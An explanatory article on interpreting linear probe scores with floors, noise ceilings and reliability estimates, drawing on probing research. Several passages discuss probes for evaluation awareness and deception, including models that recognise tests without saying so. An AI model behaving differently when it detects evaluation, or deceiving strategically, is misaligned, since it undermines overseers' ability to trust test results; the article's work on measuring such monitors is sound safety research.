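# Correcting linear probe scores for label noise and limited data before making AI safety claims

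## What a probe score measures and what can lower it

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt comes from a safety test. They treat the probe's score on new examples as evidence of whether the network represents that property. The score can also be low for reasons unrelated to the network, such as mislabelled examples, too few examples of rare behaviour, or inputs that do not contain the answer. Other sciences faced this problem earlier. Psychologists have corrected correlations for noisy measurement since Charles Spearman's work in the early twentieth century, and neuroscientists compare their models with a "noise ceiling", the best score that noisy brain recordings allow. Researchers can apply both methods to probes, though both can mislead.

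### Activations, probes and scores

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word, and passes the list on to the next layer. Each list typically contains several thousand numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each list as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a linear probe as a flat plane that divides the "yes" points from the "no" points. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training the probe means finding good weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since they take readings without influencing the model.

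Suppose that a model has only two activations and that the probe subtracts the second from the first. A prompt with activations 1.5 and −0.6 gets an output of 2.1, and any output above zero counts as "this is a test". A researcher tries the probe on a held-out test set of six prompts that were not used in its training. The three prompts that really are tests get 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and the three ordinary user prompts get 0.4, −0.8 and −1.5. Accuracy is the share of prompts on the right side of zero, which here is four out of six, or 0.67. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher output than a random negative one. The test prompt has the higher output in eight of the nine possible pairs of a test and an ordinary prompt, so AUROC is 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely when one class is rare. If 95% of replies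 are honest, a probe that answers "honest" every time has an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.5.

For graded labels, such as difficulty ratings, researchers report a correlation or R². A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the labels. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average label, so it also penalises predictions that are on the wrong scale. If the true ratings are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 but R² is −0.5.

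The test set has to be separate because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set perfectly, even when the labels are random. Probes chosen from a large group for their high scores also need a separate test, because those scores are partly luck. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, picked the best layer for each dataset on one benchmark, and then validated the six selected probes separately.

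### The claims and what a mistake costs

A typical claim of presence is that a model represents that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made this claim about six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They wrote 16 pairs of short prompts, with a real user announced in one prompt and an AI evaluator in the other, and used the average difference in activations as the probe's weights. They tested the probe on a held-out set of 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

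A claim that a model represents a concept can be wrong because the probe has picked up something else. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, then had another model rewrite chat messages in benchmark format. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. It also classed none of a set of conversational test prompts as evaluation, so it produced both false positives and false negatives. A false claim of presence may give a developer the confidence to deploy a "test-awareness monitor" that reacts to multiple-choice layout.

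Wrongly concluding that a model has no concept of X is usually more dangerous than wrongly concluding that it has one. If evaluators conclude that a model cannot tell tests from real use, they will take its good behaviour in tests as a guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Checking what the model writes does little to prevent this mistake. An automated judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of the outputs of each model that Heidari and colleagues studied, although the probes separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models.

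A probe can read a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision models, probes could read accurate object counts from some activations that no longer affected the answer, but could recover little from others that did affect it. To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see whether its behaviour changes, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues argue from their work on a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

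### Why a score can be low although the concept is there

Low scores are common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers prepared for studying test awareness that it does not voice. The best of ten probes for predicting a telltale marker in the model's output reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them the confidence interval included chance. The model may have represented the concept only weakly at that point, but there are at least five other possible explanations for such a score.

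Errors in the test labels are the simplest cause of a lower score. Suppose an annotator in the toy example wrongly marks the prompt with output 2.1 as an ordinary user prompt. Accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and AUROC from 0.89 to 0.63, even though the model and the probe haven't changed. Such errors are hard to avoid for some safety concepts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labeling a reply "strategically deceptive" requires knowing what the model believes and intends, and that a model which tells a falsehood may only be playing a role.

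There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is in probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 when success meant one correct deterministic answer and 0.76 when it meant a correct majority vote over five random samples. They suggest that the deterministic label is less noisy. That is plausible, but the 7B version of the same model showed almost no difference (0.79 and 0.80), and for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B the AUROC was lower with the deterministic label (0.68) than with the majority vote (0.85).

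Errors in the training labels make the probe worse by pulling its weights away from the best ones. If the errors are random and equally common in both directions, they largely cancel out over many examples, so more training data removes much of their effect. Errors in the test labels lower the measured score, and more test data makes the estimate of that lowered score more precise without correcting it.

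Even with perfect labels, a probe may score low because it had too few training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from very few positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, adding many negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. The models were the same throughout, so the gains with few positives came from the training set alone. The number of examples needed depends on the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that it matters whether a concept lies along one direction in the activations or several.

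Sometimes the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, which limits how well any model can represent it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a case where this limit is known exactly. Small transformers estimated an effect from the results of several simulated studies, which required inferring how much the studies truly differed. When Garg changed the data so that sampling noise swamped those differences, the R² for reading the variation out of the activations fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The best R² achievable from the inputs also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the lower probe score does not by itself show that the representation broke down.

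The last explanation is that the activations hold the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a position that the probe doesn't read. The standard example of the first is Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe has an accuracy of 0.74 when each square is labeled black, white or empty, but 0.99 when the labels are mine, theirs and empty, from the point of view of the player to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so a fixed set of weights for "black" cannot work, even though the activations contain the information. The token position also affects the score. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the models Heidari and colleagues studied, activations at the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance after that, while an average over all tokens still separated the prompts in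 the middle layers.

### The chain of limits

These explanations fit into an order. Graded against the truth, and over an unlimited supply of test examples, scores obey

trained probe ≤ best linear probe ≤ best possible readout of the activations ≤ best prediction from the input.

The trained probe scores below the best linear probe because its training examples were few or badly labelled. The best linear probe scores below the best possible readout when the information is not encoded linearly. In black-and-white Othello, the linear probe scores 0.74 and a nonlinear one about 0.89, while the best prediction from the input would score exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. A trained nonlinear probe's score is only a lower bound on the best readout's score, and can be lower than a linear probe's. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe scored 0.76 to the linear probe's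 0.64 when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, but 0.67 to the linear probe's 0.70 at medium length.

The final link holds because the model computes its activations from the input and so cannot add information about the answer. (If the model has already written some text at random, that text counts as input too.) For R², Garg states the limit as

R² ≤ 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T),

where T is the true value and I the full input. The numerator is the variation in T that remains, on average, when one knows everything in the input. Whatever the input leaves open, no probe on any layer can fill in.

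Deep layers are worth probing because they can make information easier to use, even though each layer can only lose information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only in the photograph. In their measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the representations of the language model BERT provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence, and they are much easier to use. Restricting probes to linear ones is useful because an unrestricted probe, given activations that preserve the whole sentence, could recover anything the sentence implies, whether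 or not the model had computed it.

### Three ceilings

Nothing in the chain mentions label noise, because the chain compares predictions with the truth. A researcher has only labels. If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, equally often in both classes, a probe whose true accuracy is a will show a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect predictor of the true value would get when graded against noisy labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect probe scores 0.90. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers test how well a model's activations predict brain recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that a raw score there mixes the quality of the model with the reliability of the recordings. In probing, the labels take the place of the recordings.

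The information ceiling, the last term of the chain, is the best score any predictor could reach from the full input. Only richer inputs can raise it, not better annotation. The data ceiling is the expected score of a probe trained on the available number of examples if the concept is fully readable. More examples raise it.

When several ceilings apply, the reachable score lies below each of them. Suppose the input allows a best true accuracy of 0.80 and one test label in ten is wrong at random. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so comparing a probe only with the noise ceiling of 0.90 would wrongly attribute to the model a shortfall caused by the inputs. None of the three ceilings accounts for a nonlinear code or a badly chosen layer, so a probe can score far below all of them even when the model's activations encode the concept.

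### Why ceilings matter most for claims of absence

If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, their activations must differ, but identical outputs don't show that the activations are identical. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that a probe can show that a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and a linear probe, which reduces thousands of numbers to one, loses nearly all of it. Even when a probe does show a distinction, it may be the wrong one, as with Devbunova's benchmark layout. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies a similar rule to experiments that intervene on a model, where a negative result supports only "not established".

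The ceiling, the score a perfect probe could reach, matters most when a researcher claims that a concept is absent. If the ceiling is 0.55, an accuracy of 0.52 is almost no evidence about the model. If the ceiling is 0.95, and the researcher has shown that the same procedure finds concepts known to be present, 0.52 is real evidence that no linear probe reads the concept well at that layer. A claim that a concept is present depends much less on the ceiling, since its main test is whether the score beats a floor, the score reachable from simple information such as the words of the prompt.

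Dividing a chance-level score by a ceiling cannot turn it into evidence that a model represents what the probe is looking for. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used matched pairs of small symbolic worlds to look in a language model's activations for the continuation of a path it had not chosen. Accuracy was 0.521 against a chance level of 0.5, with a p-value of 0.18, meaning that luck alone would produce a result at least this good about 18% of the time. Sion drew no conclusion about whether the model represented the unchosen path. If noisy labels had capped accuracy at 0.55, the probe would have covered 0.021 of the available 0.05 above chance, and a paper could report that it "recovered 42% of the achievable signal". But the correction multiplies both the score above chance and its margin of error by twenty, so the p-value is still 0.18.

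## Setting a floor and a ceiling for the claim

A probe that detects test prompts with an accuracy of 0.90 tells us something about the model if the layout of the prompts predicts the label no better than chance. If layout alone also gives 0.90, it tells us almost nothing. Garg therefore places every probe score between two reference scores, and asks researchers to make three choices before they look at any results. They name the target T, which is the quantity the probe predicts. They name the restricted information O, some simple part or summary of the input that might give the target away. And they name the full information I, which is everything the model received. For R², the reference scores are

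floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor.

The ceiling is the information ceiling, and the floor is the same formula with O in place of I. Since O is part of I, the ceiling can never lie below the floor. The normalised score, which Garg writes as U, is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

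Despite the name, a probe can score below the floor, because a model may discard information that was easy to read from its input. The floor is a threshold for evidence, so a score at or below it doesn't show that the activations hold any information about T beyond what can be inferred from O.

Suppose that evaluators probe for test awareness, that layout alone allows an accuracy of 0.80, and that the whole prompt allows 0.95. A probe with an accuracy of 0.89 has recovered 0.09 of the available 0.15, or 60%. If the evaluators had picked prompt length as their O, with a floor of 0.60, the same probe would have recovered 83%. Anyone free to choose O afterwards could choose the more flattering number, so the choice has to come from the question and come first. (For accuracy and AUROC the subtraction works in the same way, but U is then no longer a share of explained variance.)

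### A lower score from the same quality of representation

In Garg's main experiment, a simulated meta-analysis, small transformers pool the results of 32 studies in each example. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², the uncertainty that comes from its limited sample. The studies' true effects also differ, with a variance τ² that is not among the model's inputs. A good estimator weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the sum of the weights, S₁, measures how much information the studies together provide about the overall effect.

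Garg probed for log S₁. The floor used only the list of sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the estimates. A probe can beat the floor only if the activations contain information about τ², which a model has to infer from how widely the estimates scatter. Because the data were simulated, Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly. Garg then did the same for the shifted data, in which sampling noise dominates. The results for the largest model were as follows.

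| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The share of the headroom hardly changed after the shift, and the small rise is within the variation between training runs. The inputs had become less informative, and the probe recovered about the same share of the information that remained. Someone who saw only the raw scores would conclude that the shift had damaged the representation, especially as the model's prediction error rose twelvefold.

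This doesn't show that the model performed equally well. Its error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an estimator that is given the true τ². No model could match that estimator from the inputs, and Garg did not compute the lowest error a model could reach. Some of the extra error may therefore come from poor use of a representation that was still good.

Normalising can also bring very different raw scores close together. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity truly varies from cell to cell. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone (how thoroughly the laboratory measured each cell) gave a floor of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The ceiling was 0.97 on both, so the probe recovered 57% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the first dataset and 52%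 on the second.

### Two ways to lose the headroom

The headroom has a simple meaning. Multiplied by the variance of T, it equals the average squared change in the best prediction of T when someone who knew only O learns the rest of the input:

headroom × Var(T) = E[(E[T | I] − E[T | O])²].

If the best guess hardly changes, there is no headroom, and no probe score is very informative. Garg shows that this can happen in two ways. Suppose T depends on O and a hidden quantity Z, and the model must infer Z from X, the rest of the input.

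In the first case, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, T barely depends on Z. If a unit change in Z changes T by at most L, then

headroom ≤ E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T).

Knowing Z would add little even if it could be read perfectly from X, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. A test-awareness dataset has this problem if nearly all of its test prompts are multiple-choice and almost none of its ordinary prompts are.

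In the second case, weak identification, T may depend strongly on Z, but X reveals little about it. If T can vary by at most M as Z changes, then

headroom ≤ M² × MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)),

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much X reveals about Z once O is known. Here the ceiling falls towards the floor. Test prompts copied word for word from real user traffic would have this effect, since nothing in them distinguishes a test from real use.

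The right fix depends on whether the floor is too high or the ceiling is too low. When the floor is too high, researchers need examples in which the simple cue and the label disagree, such as Devbunova's chat messages rewritten in benchmark format. When the ceiling is too low, they need more informative inputs. In the meta-analysis, the headroom shrank by 0.44, and the falling ceiling accounts for 0.36 of that, so the main cause was weak identification. Garg also varied the two causes separately in simulated gene data, and the headroom stayed large only when the target depended on the hidden quantity and the evidence revealed that quantity.

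### Four published claims against a text floor

Garg then applied the method to four well-known claims about language models, using floors that can be computed without a language model. O was a count of short sequences of letters or words for names, statements and conversations, and a summary of the moves for Othello.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
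| Coordinates of US places (R²) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates of New York City places (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age group (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
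| User's gender (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The first claim is Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 report that Llama-2 represents where places are. The spelling of a place's name reveals a good deal about its location, but the probes score well above this floor for the world and the United States. For New York City, the 70-billion-parameter model's score is within the floor's margin of error, and the 7-billion model's score (0.22) is below it. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, so the scores cannot distinguish a representation of the city's geography from information in the names themselves.

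For Othello, the floor was the accuracy possible from knowing only which player had placed a disc on each square, ignoring all later flips. The linear probe for black and white scores below that floor, so disc placement is enough to explain its accuracy. With labels relative to the player to move, a linear probe recovers 92% of what the flips add. The claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board still holds, but among linear probes, only those using relative labels support it.

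Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that models represent truth along a direction that carries over between datasets. The text floor, which is the score a classifier gets from wording alone, is near chance within most of their datasets, but it reaches 0.97 to 0.99 within two sets of statements comparing numbers. Probes trained and tested on those two sets therefore provide little evidence for the claim. The transfer results are much stronger evidence. When both classifiers are trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text floor is at chance, while the probes score 0.97. Beating the text floor still doesn't show that the direction encodes truth in particular, because a probe that detects how plausible or familiar a statement is might pass the same test.

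In two other transfers, the cues reversed. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong (an accuracy of 0.00). On the same transfer, the published probes scored 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The score of 0.07 suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned much the same cue. Garg did not normalise scores in such cases, because a floor far below chance would make almost any probe look good.

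The weakest case comes from Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. Word counts predict gender almost as well as the probes do, and age and education at least as well. The conversations came from models told to play users with those attributes, so the attributes show in the text by design. (The text in deception datasets can reveal the labels in a similar way.) Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

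The shares in the last two rows mean very little because the headroom is so small. With 600 test conversations, an accuracy of 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.006. Dividing by a headroom of 0.02 gives the share a standard error of 0.29. When the headroom is this small, it is better to report the raw probe score next to the floor.

### What errors in the floor and ceiling do

Garg set the ceiling to 1 in these reanalyses because nobody can calculate how accurately the best possible predictor would locate a town from its name. That value is exact for Othello and the highest possible elsewhere, so it can only make a positive U too low. For world places, a true ceiling of 0.95 would raise the share recovered from 0.77 to 0.88. Errors in the labels would also lower the reachable score. Whether a probe beats the floor doesn't depend on the ceiling, so that comparison is the safest part of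 the reanalysis.

An error in the opposite direction is more worrying. Write R for the probe score, F for the floor and C for the ceiling. Then

U = (R − F) / (C − F) and 1 − U = (C − R) / (C − F).

If the estimated ceiling is too low, the denominator of the first fraction shrinks and nothing else in it changes, so U goes up for any probe above the floor. If the estimated floor is too low, the denominator of the second fraction grows, the unrecovered share shrinks, and U again goes up, for any probe below the ceiling. The sizes of the two effects follow from the derivatives:

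∂U/∂F = −(C − R) / (C − F)² and ∂U/∂C = −(R − F) / (C − F)².

If a probe scores 0.70 with a true floor of 0.50 and a true ceiling of 0.90, U is 0.50. Estimating the floor as 0.40 raises U to 0.60, estimating the ceiling as 0.80 raises it to 0.67, and making both errors raises it to 0.75. The first derivative also shows that an error in the floor changes U most when the probe's score is close to the floor, where a claim of presence is already doubtful.

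Both mistakes are easy to make because researchers usually estimate the floor and the ceiling by training predictors on O and on I, and a trained predictor tends to fall short of the best one. In Garg's results, the estimated ceiling for log S₁ on the original data was 0.63 with only linear predictors, against an exact value of 0.82. The linear probe scored 0.60, so it appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but the exact reference points and a wider choice of probes gave 78%. Researchers can address this by trying several kinds of predictor, as Garg did in the main analyses with linear regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, and by picking the best one on data kept apart from the final test.

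### How a probe can beat a ceiling

A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that a model's activations cannot hold more information about T than its input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this to argue, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that if BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, then probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". They proposed measuring the gain over a control function, a deliberately reduced version of the representation that keeps, say, only the identity of the word. On part-of-speech labels, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages, mostly because a word by itself usually determines its part of speech.

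The same argument is also a problem for Garg's text floors. The letter sequences in a place name almost determine the name, so an ideal predictor with unlimited data would do about as well from O as from I, and the formulas would give a headroom close to zero. The published reanalysis instead measures what a predictor can learn from the text given only the probe's own training examples. The headroom above this floor is what the language model contributes from its training and its computation. I think this is the quantity most readers care about, but it depends on the size of the training set and the choice of predictor, so a study should report both.

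Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that a probe should measure what a limited reader, such as a linear classifier, can extract, rather than the total information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* also accounts for limited data and proves that the data-processing inequality fails for what a learner can extract from a finite number of examples. A probe on activations can therefore beat a ceiling estimated by training on raw text, and a normalised score above 1 usually means that the estimated ceiling is too low. With very few examples, probes on BERT's long vectors overfit and predicted worse than the overall label frequencies alone, so a probe below the floor may just need more data.

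### Several floors instead of one

Often no single choice of O is right. In that case, Garg recommends a nested sequence of floors, each adding information to the one before. For Othello, the first floor used only the move number and the square's position. The second added information about the most recent moves, and the third added who had placed a disc on each square.

| Floor uses | Floor, black/white | Linear probe's share, black/white | Linear probe's share, mine/theirs |
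|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Position and recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Position, recent moves and disc placement | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The result for relative labels holds against every floor. The result for black and white depends on whether disc placement counts as simple information. Readers can see this in the table without having to trust the researcher's choice of floor. For test awareness, a sequence might start with prompt length, then add layout, then word counts. Adding information can never lower the true floor, although estimates sometimes dip slightly. The sequence has to stop before O includes the whole input, because that would leave no headroom by definition.

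### Control tasks

An older baseline is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because they worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "run" might be labelled an adjective wherever it occurs. A second probe of the same kind learns to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

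On part-of-speech labels from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a far greater capacity to memorise. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes on that layer rely on it.

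Researchers still use control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. A probe that detects test prompts by their multiple-choice layout would have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property. Only a floor can reveal a cue that correlates with the label.

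Low selectivity can mislead as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model for the label, which scored 74.48% on a random-label control. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation, which fails because the labels depend on the word and the representation contains the word.

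Safety researchers face a further difficulty because their labels usually belong to whole prompts. If each prompt gets its own random label, no probe, however powerful, can predict the labels of new prompts, and control accuracy is about 0.5. The random labels therefore have to depend on something that recurs across prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will succeed when patched into another run, and states from earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which shows how well a probe can recover position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against this second control, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, with an AUROC higher than the control's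 by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The shuffle works much like a floor, because position can't explain the difference. For test awareness, researchers could shuffle labels within each prompt template.

### Conditional probing and output confidence

Subtracting a floor from a probe score has a weakness of its own. Imagine a layer that encodes the part of speech of ambiguous words and nothing else. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on that layer would score below a probe on word identity, and the subtraction would give a negative number, even though the layer holds exactly what word identity lacks. Hewitt and colleagues fix this by giving the baseline to both probes:

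conditional gain = score from (baseline and activations) − score from (baseline alone).

In ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss occurred because the second layer holds less information about word identity.

However, the method has no ceiling, and Garg shows that this can make its results misleading. Under the shift in the meta-analysis, the conditional gain for log S₁ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom, estimated with the same linear predictors, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom, or the conditional share, was 0.95 both times, although the gain alone would make the representation look half as good after the shift. With ideal predictors, the conditional share is never lower than U, so U can understate what the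 activations add but not overstate it. The conditional comparison also explains the odd −0.30 for Othello. Adding the activations to disc placement changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001, so they neither helped nor noticeably hurt that probe.

When the target is whether a model's answer is wrong, a good choice of baseline is the model's own output confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen words. A monitor can read that without touching the activations, and a probe may largely repeat it. To remove its influence, researchers can compute a partial correlation, which is the correlation between probe output P and target T with confidence C held fixed:

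r(P, T | C) = (r_PT − r_PC × r_TC) / √((1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_TC²)).

If the probe correlates with errors at 0.5, and confidence correlates with both at −0.6, the partial correlation is 0.14 / 0.64, or 0.22. Controlling for confidence therefore removes more than half of the raw correlation. Such a probe easily passes a random-label control because confidence predicts errors, but it adds much less to a monitor than its raw score suggests. If the measure of confidence is noisy, the formula removes too little of its effect.

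## Measuring how reliable the labels are

The floor and the information ceiling don't account for label noise. To estimate the noise ceiling, researchers need to know how random the labels are. They can't measure this from a single set of labels, so they need a second set for the same examples.

### The measurement model

Suppose that annotators rate how deceptive each of several hundred transcripts is, on a scale from 1 to 7. The standard model splits every rating into a true value and a random error:

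Lᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here Lᵢⱼ is the j-th rating of transcript i, Tᵢ is the transcript's true value and eᵢⱼ is the error. The errors average to zero for every transcript and are independent of one another. If the true values vary across transcripts with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the reliability of a single rating is

ρ₁ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The "true value" here is only the average of all the ratings that the same procedure could produce. The textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that averaging cancels random errors but not persistent ones, so any flaw in the procedure becomes part of the true value. For example, ratings can be perfectly reliable even if they are wrong because every annotator mistakes sarcasm for deceit.

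Reliability also depends on the transcripts. Suppose it is 0.64 on a varied set. If a researcher then keeps only borderline cases and the spread of true values halves, τ² falls to a quarter and reliability drops to 0.31, even though the annotators are just as careful. Researchers therefore need to measure reliability on the examples they use to test the probe, rather than reuse a figure from another dataset.

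### Estimating reliability from repeated labels

The usual estimate is the intraclass correlation, which compares the disagreement within items to the differences between items. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, use its simplest version, which ignores who gave which rating. With K ratings per item,

reliability of one rating = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) MSW)

reliability of the average of K ratings = 1 − MSW / MSB.

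MSW is the average variance among the ratings of the same item. MSB is K times the variance of the item averages. Suppose that two annotators give four transcripts the ratings (1, 3), (4, 2), (5, 5) and (6, 6). The variances within the pairs are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so MSW is 1. The averages are 2, 3, 5 and 6, with a variance of 3.33, so MSB is 6.67. One rating then has an estimated reliability of 5.67 / 7.67, or 0.74, and the average of two has 0.85. (Four transcripts are far too few for a real estimate.)

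If one annotator is stricter than the other on every transcript, this version of the intraclass correlation counts the difference as noise. That is correct when the annotators label different parts of the test set, because strictness then varies from item to item. When one annotator labels the whole test set, their strictness is a constant shift, which doesn't affect a correlation. A two-way version of the intraclass correlation can separate that shift from the noise.

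Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k and leaves the true values alone. Substituting σ²/k for σ² in the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

Researchers can use it to predict how much additional annotators would help before paying for them. The table also gives the highest correlation any probe could reach with the averaged ratings, which is the square root of the ratings' reliability.

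| Ratings averaged | Reliability if ρ₁ = 0.64 | Best correlation | Reliability if ρ₁ = 0.30 | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The derivation in *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) shows that the formula requires all the ratings of an item to have the same expected value and equally large, independent errors. Adding careless annotators to careful ones therefore helps less than the formula predicts. Li and Ni warn that the reliability must refer to the same number of ratings as the labels in the test. A researcher who grades a probe against single ratings needs ρ₁, even if the paper that released the dataset reports the higher reliability of a three-person average.

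When each item has many repetitions, researchers often split them at random into two halves and correlate the halves' averages across items. That correlation is the reliability of half the data, and the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) did this for a measure of how much irrelevant text in the prompt changes a language model's performance on each question, based on 20 trials with the text and 20 without. The halves correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and at 0.50 on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, which gives full-data reliabilities of about 0.84 and 0.67.

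The paper's claim that different models' profiles hardly correlate depends on these figures, because the low correlations could have meant that each profile was mostly noise. But on MMLU-Pro every model's reliability was at least 0.75, which is too high for noise alone to explain correlations near zero. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as 0.22 or more.

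### Which repetitions count

A reliability figure depends on what the researcher repeated. If a language-model judge always gives its most probable answer, running it again on the same transcripts with the same instruction produces identical labels and an apparent reliability of 1, although a slightly different instruction might change many of them. Human annotators who remember their earlier answers cause a similar problem, because their second labels are not independent of their first.

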